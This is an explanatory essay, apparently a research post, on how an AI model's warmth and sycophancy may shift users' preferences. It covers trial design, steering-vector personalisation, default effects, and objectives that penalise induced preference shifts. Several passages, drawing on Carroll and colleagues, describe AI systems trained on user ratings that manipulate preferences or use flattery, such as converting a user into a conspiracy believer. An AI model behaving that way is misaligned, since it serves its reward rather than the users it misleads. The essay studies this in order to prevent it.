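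The researchers found no sign that choosing mattered, but the comparison is not quite fair because it leaves out people in the choice group who picked something other than what they had first said, while the assignment group still includes people who would have done so. Participants also read only one article, which took minutes. The outcome was an opinion about marijuana, whereas choosing mainly seems to affect how much people like what they chose.

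When a menu has three or more positions, such as ChatGPT's More, Default and Less, the data no longer determine the effect on each kind of chooser, so researchers have to rely on what people said they would choose. In the news study, between 16 and 19 percent of people in each preference group later chose something other than what they had said. Researchers usually assume that these changes of mind are unrelated to how people respond to the articles.

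On that assumption, reading Fox rather than MSNBC increased opposition to legalisation by 0.044 among people who preferred the Food Network, 0.035 among those who preferred Fox and 0.018 among those who preferred MSNBC. Only the first two effects were statistically significant. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues suggest that people who avoid political news may be the most open to influence, but the margins of error are wide enough that all three groups could have responded equally.

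Knox and colleagues also show how to test how much depends on this assumption. Researchers allow people who say they would choose an option to differ somewhat from people who actually choose it, then calculate the range of possible effects. Among those who preferred the Food Network, a difference of only 0.02 on the opinion scale would make an effect of zero possible. For assistants, researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by offering only two manners, or by letting people try each manner before they say which they would choose.

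### A trial for assistants

One trial could combine all of these designs. Researchers would recruit people who are new to the assistant and let them try a cool version (3 on Ruth's scale) and a warm one (7). Participants would say which version they would choose and place a slider that has no starting position. A few days later, the researchers would randomly put them in one of five groups for 12 weeks:

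- a cool assistant that they cannot adjust
- a warm assistant that they cannot adjust
- a choice between the two, which they then keep
- a slider that starts at 3
- a slider that starts at 7

On the last day, participants would again mark their preferred setting on a blank slider. They would mark it again after two weeks without the assistant, and a final time after using each version for a week, in random order. To give them a reason to answer honestly, the researchers would let them use the assistant at their final setting for another month.

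The final week with each version separates learning from a change in taste. After 12 weeks with only the cool assistant, people have had little chance to learn whether they like warmth. If the warm group wants more warmth only because it has learned what warmth is like, the cool group should want just as much after trying it. The test is imperfect because a week may be too short to learn from and may itself shift people's taste a little.

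The main outcome would be the final slider position. Participants would also choose between unlabelled warm and cool replies to the same message, so that this measure does not depend on how they interpret the slider's numbers. Ratings would measure liking, and the number of voluntary visits would give some indication of wanting. Researchers would also ask participants, while they are away from the assistant, which version they think they should be using. The warm and cool versions would have to agree with users equally often, because the steering vector in the British trial changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The researchers would clear saved notes and custom instructions before each blank-slider question and send weekly test messages to check for drift.

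Twelve weeks is three times as long as the longest trials so far. If taste moved a tenth of the way towards the current setting each month, as in the drifting slider, the tastes of the cool and warm groups would be 0.4 points apart after one month and about 1.1 points after three.

| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| The assistant's manner changed people's taste | The cool and warm groups still choose different settings at the end, and their choices between unlabelled replies differ in the same direction |
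| People discovered a taste they already had | The groups differ after the break but not after trying both versions |
| Short-lived fatigue or a shifted standard of comparison | The groups differ on the last day of week 12 but not after the break |
| Inertia | The two slider groups have different settings in week 12, but the difference disappears when they get a blank slider |
| Choosing made people like their choice more | Of the people who asked for warmth at the start, those free to choose want more of it at the end than those assigned it |
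| People who pick warmth were different to begin with | People who asked for warmth at the start want more of it at the end, whichever version they used |
| Needs changed for outside reasons | All five groups move by about the same amount |
| Tactics or wording | Slider positions change when researchers change the label or the stated purpose, but choices between unlabelled replies do not |
| The assistant drifted | Replies to the test messages become warmer or cooler at a fixed setting |

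Several of these explanations could be true together, and the repeated questions would help measure how much each contributes. Suppose the warm group's average is 1.2 points above the cool group's on the last day of week 12, 0.8 points above it after the break and 0.5 points above it after everyone has tried both versions. Then about 0.4 points of the original gap were short-lived, 0.3 came from differences in what people had learned, and 0.5 look like a lasting change in taste.

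Dropouts would be the biggest practical problem, because people who dislike their assigned assistant are more likely to leave, and the remaining groups are then no longer comparable. Researchers could let participants refuse their assigned version and stay in the study. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) shows that this can still give a valid estimate if everyone who refuses goes back to the option they had named as their favourite. The estimate applies only to people who would accept the other version.

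### How many people it would take

Suppose the warm assistant raises people's final settings by 0.2 standard deviations compared with the cool one, about the size of the effects in the three-week sycophancy trial. If settings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that is half a point on the slider. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that is not there and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that is. These targets correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

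n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

If a third of participants drop out, each group has to start with 588 people, or 2,940 across all five. The British researchers recruited more than that across their two studies. Adjusting for participants' initial slider positions could reduce the number needed, because those positions explain some of the variation in the final ones. If the two correlate at 0.6, each group needs only 64 percent as many people, or 251 at the end.

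Detecting the same effect takes more participants if it occurs only in people who would choose warmth. If they make up 60 percent of the sample, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on them changes a whole group's average by only 0.12 standard deviations. By the two-option calculation, the study would then need about 1,090 people per group, before any adjustment for initial positions. If the researchers compare only people who asked for warmth at the start, about 650 per group are enough, provided that most of them would have kept that choice.

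## What should a developer learn from the settings people choose?

A trial like that would take months, and in the meantime a company has to decide how to use the settings it has on record. It can give Ruth the warm replies she asked for, and it can also use her choice to set a default or train a model for other people. Her choice may be a good reason to give her warm replies but poor evidence of what everyone else wants.

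### How software turns requests into a profile

People tell an assistant what they want in passing, with requests such as "make it shorter", as well as through menus. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn such requests into a lasting steering vector. For each past conversation, their software compares the model's activations for its first reply with those for the reply it gave after the user's feedback. It averages the differences over all S conversations with that user:

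v = (1/S) × Σ (h_revised − h_first)

The software then uses v to steer its replies to new questions. Topics vary between conversations, so their effects should mostly cancel out in the average and leave the changes the user keeps asking for.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, which were language models playing people with public LinkedIn profiles. Another language model, given the same profile, judged replies on new topics. The best version of the method raised the smaller of two assistants from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale, a gap equivalent to winning about four comparisons in five. But in a check on five users, each user's own vector beat other users' vectors by only 32 to 72 points on that assistant. Much of the gain may therefore have come from changes that nearly everyone wanted.

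An average over a user's whole history cannot represent a change in taste. If Ruth asked for cooler replies in 30 conversations in spring and warmer ones in 30 in autumn, her vector would show no preference about warmth. A single vector also cannot make replies warm after bad news and brisk during spreadsheet work, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The software could also underestimate a preference if it kept learning while the vector was in use. Suppose Ruth wants replies two points warmer than the default and says so in ten conversations, which produce a vector that adds two points of warmth. In the next ten, the steered replies are already warm enough, so she asks only for other changes. Averaging over all 20 conversations would cut the vector to one point, even though she still wants two.

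Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built profiles that fade. Their assistant offers help unprompted and has a separate steering vector for each of five kinds of preference:

- when it may interrupt
- which tasks matter most
- how much it may do without asking
- how it phrases things
- how it adapts to the user's surroundings

If the user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or rates one of these aspects below 3 out of 5, the software strengthens the relevant vector, up to a cap. If no recent feedback supports the vector, the software multiplies its strength by a decay factor, so the assistant gradually returns to the behaviour it learned for the whole population.

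In a study with 34 people, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as the assistant adapted over several sessions, though the rise could also have come from people getting used to the assistant. One drawback is that the assistant's profile of a user fades unless she complains, so a contented user's profile weakens until the replies start to annoy her.

A vector is also harder to correct than a saved note. Ruth can read and delete a note about her liking encouragement, but a list of thousands of numbers would mean nothing to her. A company that learns her preferences this way should at least show her the result as a position on a slider.

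### What two defaults can reveal

Menu settings are easier to interpret, but many only reflect the default. Goldin and Reck (2018 working paper; journal article 2020) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* what a company can still learn about users' preferences if it gives different defaults to two randomly chosen groups.

Suppose an assistant has only a warm and a cool manner. Of the users who start with the cool one, 30 percent end up with the warm one. Of those who start with the warm one, 80 percent do. Nobody experiences both defaults, but the groups are alike on average, so each should contain the same mix of users:

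| Kind of user | Choice if the default is cool | Choice if the default is warm | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants warm replies and acts on it | Warm | Warm | 30% |
| Wants cool replies and acts on it | Cool | Cool | 20% |
| Keeps whatever the default is | Cool | Warm | 50% |

Half of the users would choose the same manner under either default, and 30/(30 + 20) = 60 percent of them prefer warmth. A developer can't infer the other half's preferences from their choices, so the share of all users who prefer warmth could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

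Goldin and Reck applied this to a large American employer's pension plan. When new staff had to sign up, 49.1 percent joined, and when they had to opt out, 85.9 percent stayed in. So 63.2 percent would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7 percent of these wanted to join. For the rest, the estimate depends on why they followed the default. If they wanted the same things as other staff of the same age, sex, race and income, 70.9 percent of them preferred to join. If they followed it because the choice mattered too little to be worth the effort, the estimate drops to 56.1 percent.

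A company can learn more about its passive users by making the choice easier for some of them. Suppose it shows a random half of each group a prompt with sample replies. With the prompt, 35 percent end up with warmth when the default is cool, and 60 percent when the default is warm. Then 75 percent of users would choose the same manner under either default, 35 percent warm and 40 percent cool. The prompt has added 5 percentage points to the share who choose warmth and 20 points to the share who choose coolness. So only a fifth of the people who needed a prompt want warmth, compared with 60 percent of those who chose without one. A company that counted only users who open the menu unprompted would wrongly conclude that most users with a preference want warmth.

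These calculations assume that nobody picks a manner just because it is not the default, and that people who would choose the same thing either way really want it. They also assume that the default doesn't change what people prefer. This last assumption is reasonable for a new employee's pension but not for an assistant someone uses every day. If a year with the warm default led some users to prefer warmth, the method would wrongly count them as people who keep whatever they get. Using choices from the first week avoids most of this problem, but new users know least about what they like.

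### When the measure of success can change

Even if the company knew that Ruth truly wanted a 4 in January and a 7 in December, it would still have to decide which preference the assistant should try to satisfy over the year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that every obvious answer fails in some cases.

A reward function gives a number to each thing an AI system does, with higher numbers for actions the person likes more. Developers usually train a system on a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change.

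In one of the paper's examples, a system can either show a user called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, showing him a theory at every step gives a running total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three.

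Suppose the company trains the system to maximise Bob's ratings, each made in the state he is in at the time:

total = Σ R(θ_t, a_t)

Here a_t is what the system does at step t. Over any period longer than two steps, the best plan is to turn Bob into a believer and keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement in effect have this objective. They also prove a more general result for people who can change once and not change back. If the change allows a higher average reward than any plan without it, the best plan over a long enough period will always be to cause the change.

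The same arithmetic could apply to warmth. Say Ruth rates her assistant 7 out of 10 every month, and would rate it 8 if she acquired a taste for much warmer replies. To change her taste, the assistant has to be warmer than she likes for three months, and she rates each of those months 5. The company loses 6 points in total over that period, then gains 1 point a month, so it breaks even nine months after the start. A system trained on six months of ratings would not change her taste, but one trained on two years of ratings would, even if nobody at the company intended this.

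Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks at first but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods. Flattery may follow the same pattern.

An assistant that judges everything by Ruth's January taste can still have a reason to influence her taste later. If Bob starts out as a believer, the same objective makes it best to keep him one, and to convert him back if he loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that served his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

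Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Ruth.

| Objective | What the assistant tries to satisfy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste she has at each moment | It pays to give her a taste that is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The taste she ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | Her January taste | It can lock that taste in, or leave her unhappy all year |
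| Natural shifts reward | The taste she would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping her improve on that taste, and can still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her taste at each moment, without changing how her taste develops | It may leave the assistant able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her taste now, looking only one step ahead | It can favour the equivalent of clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
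| Privileged reward | One taste that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she might come to have, with none worse off than if the assistant did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

These examples prove that each failure is possible, not that it is common. The numbers in Bob's case could also fit a piano pupil who hates her first month of scales and then loves playing for the rest of her life. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only the numbers cannot separate good influence from bad, so someone has to judge what kind of influence it is.

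ParetoUD also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose Ruth's preferred warmth is either 4 or 7, and she is less satisfied the further the assistant is from it. If doing nothing means a default of 5, the assistant has to stay there, because moving up would be worse if she prefers 4 and moving down would be worse if she prefers 7. If the default is 2, the assistant could move to 4, which is better in both cases, or as high as 6, which is no worse than 2 if she prefers 4. An assistant has to write with some level of warmth, so the company would decide the outcome by choosing the default.

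### Penalising the shift

A company could also combine several tastes instead of picking one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before releasing a new recommender:

1. Train a model on past records to estimate users' preferences and predict what they will pick next.
2. Simulate how those preferences would change under the new recommender.
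3. Score the items users would pick by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them random items.
4. Train the recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores.

The researchers tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. When they trained it on all three, it scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by 30 percent, while the total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

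The total was bound to rise, since the second recommender trained on it. More encouragingly, the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on simulated users learned from records instead of on the original simulated users. The penalised recommender then reached a true total of 15.52. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 when it was really 3.36. Such estimates may rank two recommenders correctly even if they are inaccurate about how far either one moves people. The researchers also assumed they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices, which a company would have to work out for itself.

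Suppose a slider setting's score for each taste is 10 minus the distance between them. Ruth's current taste is 7, her initial taste was 4, and the company estimates that she would now want a 5 if she had spent the year with a comparison assistant. Adding the scores for these three tastes gives 10 + 7 + 8 = 25 for a setting of 7 and 8 + 9 + 10 = 27 for a setting of 5. The company would therefore choose 5 under this method, although Ruth asked for 7, and overriding her would be overbearing. The method makes more sense for choosing a default or comparing two versions of an assistant before release, when users have not yet asked for anything.

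Choosing the comparison assistant is hard. Comparing Ruth with her January self makes every change suspect, including changes from getting older or reading more. In the same 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static. Ideally, they would compare each user with a version of herself who had access to all content and full control over how her preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random recommendations instead. But random warmth settings would not be neutral, because under the exposure rule they would pull Ruth's taste towards the middle of the scale. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system.

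### Whose preference should count?

The simplest policy is to give Ruth the 7 she asked for. She knows her own life better than the company does, and overruling her would require the company to decide what is good for her. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends following instructions partly because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *our approach to the model spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* described instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. That signal can be wrong, but on this view anyone who wants to ignore Ruth's setting has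 to justify doing so.

Evidence that the assistant shaped Ruth's taste hardly weakens this argument. Most tastes have outside causes, and a waiter would still serve chilli to someone whose flatmates had taught her to like it. But respect for Ruth's autonomy justifies only the warmth of her own assistant, and gives no reason to raise the default for people who haven't asked for more.

The case for protecting earlier preferences is strongest when someone has tried to bind herself in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Either response goes against something Alice asked for. Ruth might tell her assistant in January never to go above 5, because she knows she gets used to praise. A company could respect both wishes by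 letting her lift the limit after a day's delay. Without such an instruction, her 4 in January was an ordinary setting and perhaps a guess, and it would be wrong to hold her to it after a bereavement.

A company could also ask Ruth what she endorses on reflection. But if it asks in December, the assistant may already have shaped her answer, even if she is away from it at the time.

Kanwal and Tran would govern how preferences change, without first deciding which of them is right. They propose five constraints:

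- The assistant should not set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- She should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
- The assistant's influence should stay within set limits, both in total and at each step.
- The assistant should not worsen factual errors that shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

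Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence could catch slow drift that a user would miss. In the earlier example, a default of 6 moved Ruth's taste from 4 to 5.4 in a year, by at most 0.2 points a month. A limit of 0.25 points on each month's change would not detect this. The formula for one of their limits instead caps the gap between her taste and the baseline at each step, although they describe it as a limit on speed. If her taste would otherwise have stayed at 4, the gap would be 0.38 points by the second month, which is over a cap of 0.25. Their limit on total influence adds up the gaps from every month, which come to about 11 over the year in this example.

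This approach spares the company from deciding whether Ruth should want a 4 or a 7. Kanwal and Tran also argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so an emoji setting would need less scrutiny than an assistant that remembers years of personal conversations. They criticise ParetoUD as too conservative because it would often recommend doing nothing. But they leave the size of the limits open, and enforcing any limit requires an estimate of what Ruth would otherwise have wanted. The constraint on looking back also judges the outcome by her final preferences, so an assistant that had made her love warmth would satisfy it, and the other constraints would have to prevent manipulation.

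Some influence is welcome because it teaches people something. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational or therapeutic assistant. If Ruth tries a setting of 7 and discovers that encouragement helps her finish things, her December preference is better informed than her January one. A company that tried to keep her preference at 4 would be keeping her from learning this.

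But it matters whether users would keep the new preference once they knew the facts. Suppose Ruth likes a warmth setting of 7 because the assistant keeps telling her that her job applications are excellent. Then she learns that employers have been rejecting them for faults a cooler assistant would have mentioned. If she turns the warmth down, her preference depended on a mistake, and the company should not have counted it as learning. If she turns it down only for applications and keeps it at 7 for conversation, she has kept much of her preference for warmth despite learning the facts.

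Ruth may also have changed her taste partly by choice. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, proposes that people can do this. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues based their simulated users on the idea. In their version, people move towards more "convenient" preferences, weighing the satisfaction they expect from new preferences against what they value now.

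Suppose Ruth's employer fixes its office assistant's warmth at 6. She can stay slightly annoyed every day or come to like that setting. If she comes to like it, her days get better, and there is a good case for respecting a change she made herself. But a company could satisfy nearly everyone this way by offering one setting and waiting for users to adapt. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a narrow menu suits its users. The company would learn more by unlocking the slider for a random group and seeing who moves it.

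These arguments support giving Ruth the 7 she asks for, unless she has left an instruction against it. They support more caution about using her choice to set defaults or train models. Her choice should count for more if she has tried other settings and still wants a 7 when she is well informed.

### Measures a company could take

Letting inferred preferences fade would limit how long a wrong guess lasts. Suppose the software has inferred that Ruth wants replies three points warmer than a default of 4, and this difference shrinks by a tenth each week without supporting feedback. The warmth of her replies would fall from 7 to 6.7 after one week and to 5.4 after seven. If she complained, the company would know she still wanted the warmth. If she said nothing, she might not care, or her taste might have changed along with the replies. Fading therefore steers people towards the default, which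 may itself be a product of the company's past influence. It is reasonable for preferences the software has guessed, but a setting Ruth chose herself should stay until she changes it.

For those settings, the company could ask users for a fresh choice once or twice a year, with unlabelled replies and a blank slider as in the trial. This would include people who never open the menu. The answers would show users' current preferences, but not whether the assistant had changed them. Frequent requests would annoy people, and choosing an option may slightly strengthen their preference for it. To set a default, the company needs answers from only a small random sample of users each month.

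To measure its own influence, the company needs held-out users. It could keep a random 1 percent of new users, with their consent, on an assistant whose manner stays the same while everyone else's changes. It could still improve that assistant's abilities so that these users aren't stuck with an outdated product. Suppose that after a year the held-out users choose 5.5 on average on a blank slider and everyone else chooses 6.5. If few people have dropped out, the changes in manner account for about one point of difference.

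That difference could serve as the baseline for a penalty on induced shifts. The held-out users' choices would also supply some of the reference data that retraining needs, but they would not show what people want without any assistant, because these users have spent a year with one too. 5.5 is also not necessarily the right answer, since the held-out users may never have seen replies they would have liked better. As in the trial, they should try the new manner for a week before they choose.

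Delayed ratings would help identify replies that please people at first and disappoint them later. Ruth might give flattering comments on her application a 9 when she reads them and a 4 after the employer turns her down. The 4 is better evidence of whether the comments helped. When the company asks for the later rating, it should show her the conversation again, because people remember such conversations poorly. It should ask both whether she liked the advice and whether it worked.

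Waiting a year for Ruth to judge the conversation also carries a risk, because the assistant will have had a year to change the taste she judges it by. The final-reward objective has the same weakness. A week or two should be long enough to learn something about the result of most practical advice. A decision such as changing jobs needs longer, and the company would have to accept some of that risk.

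A company that used all these measures could give Ruth her 7 without adding it to the data for the next default. It would set that default from the answers on blank sliders and report the held-out users' answers separately. Penalties in retraining could keep the default from rising to the top of the scale, but the company still wouldn't know whether 5.5 or 6.5 was better. It could avoid choosing a value for some new users by asking them to compare a few sample replies when they sign up, but it would still have to pick a number for those who skip the question.
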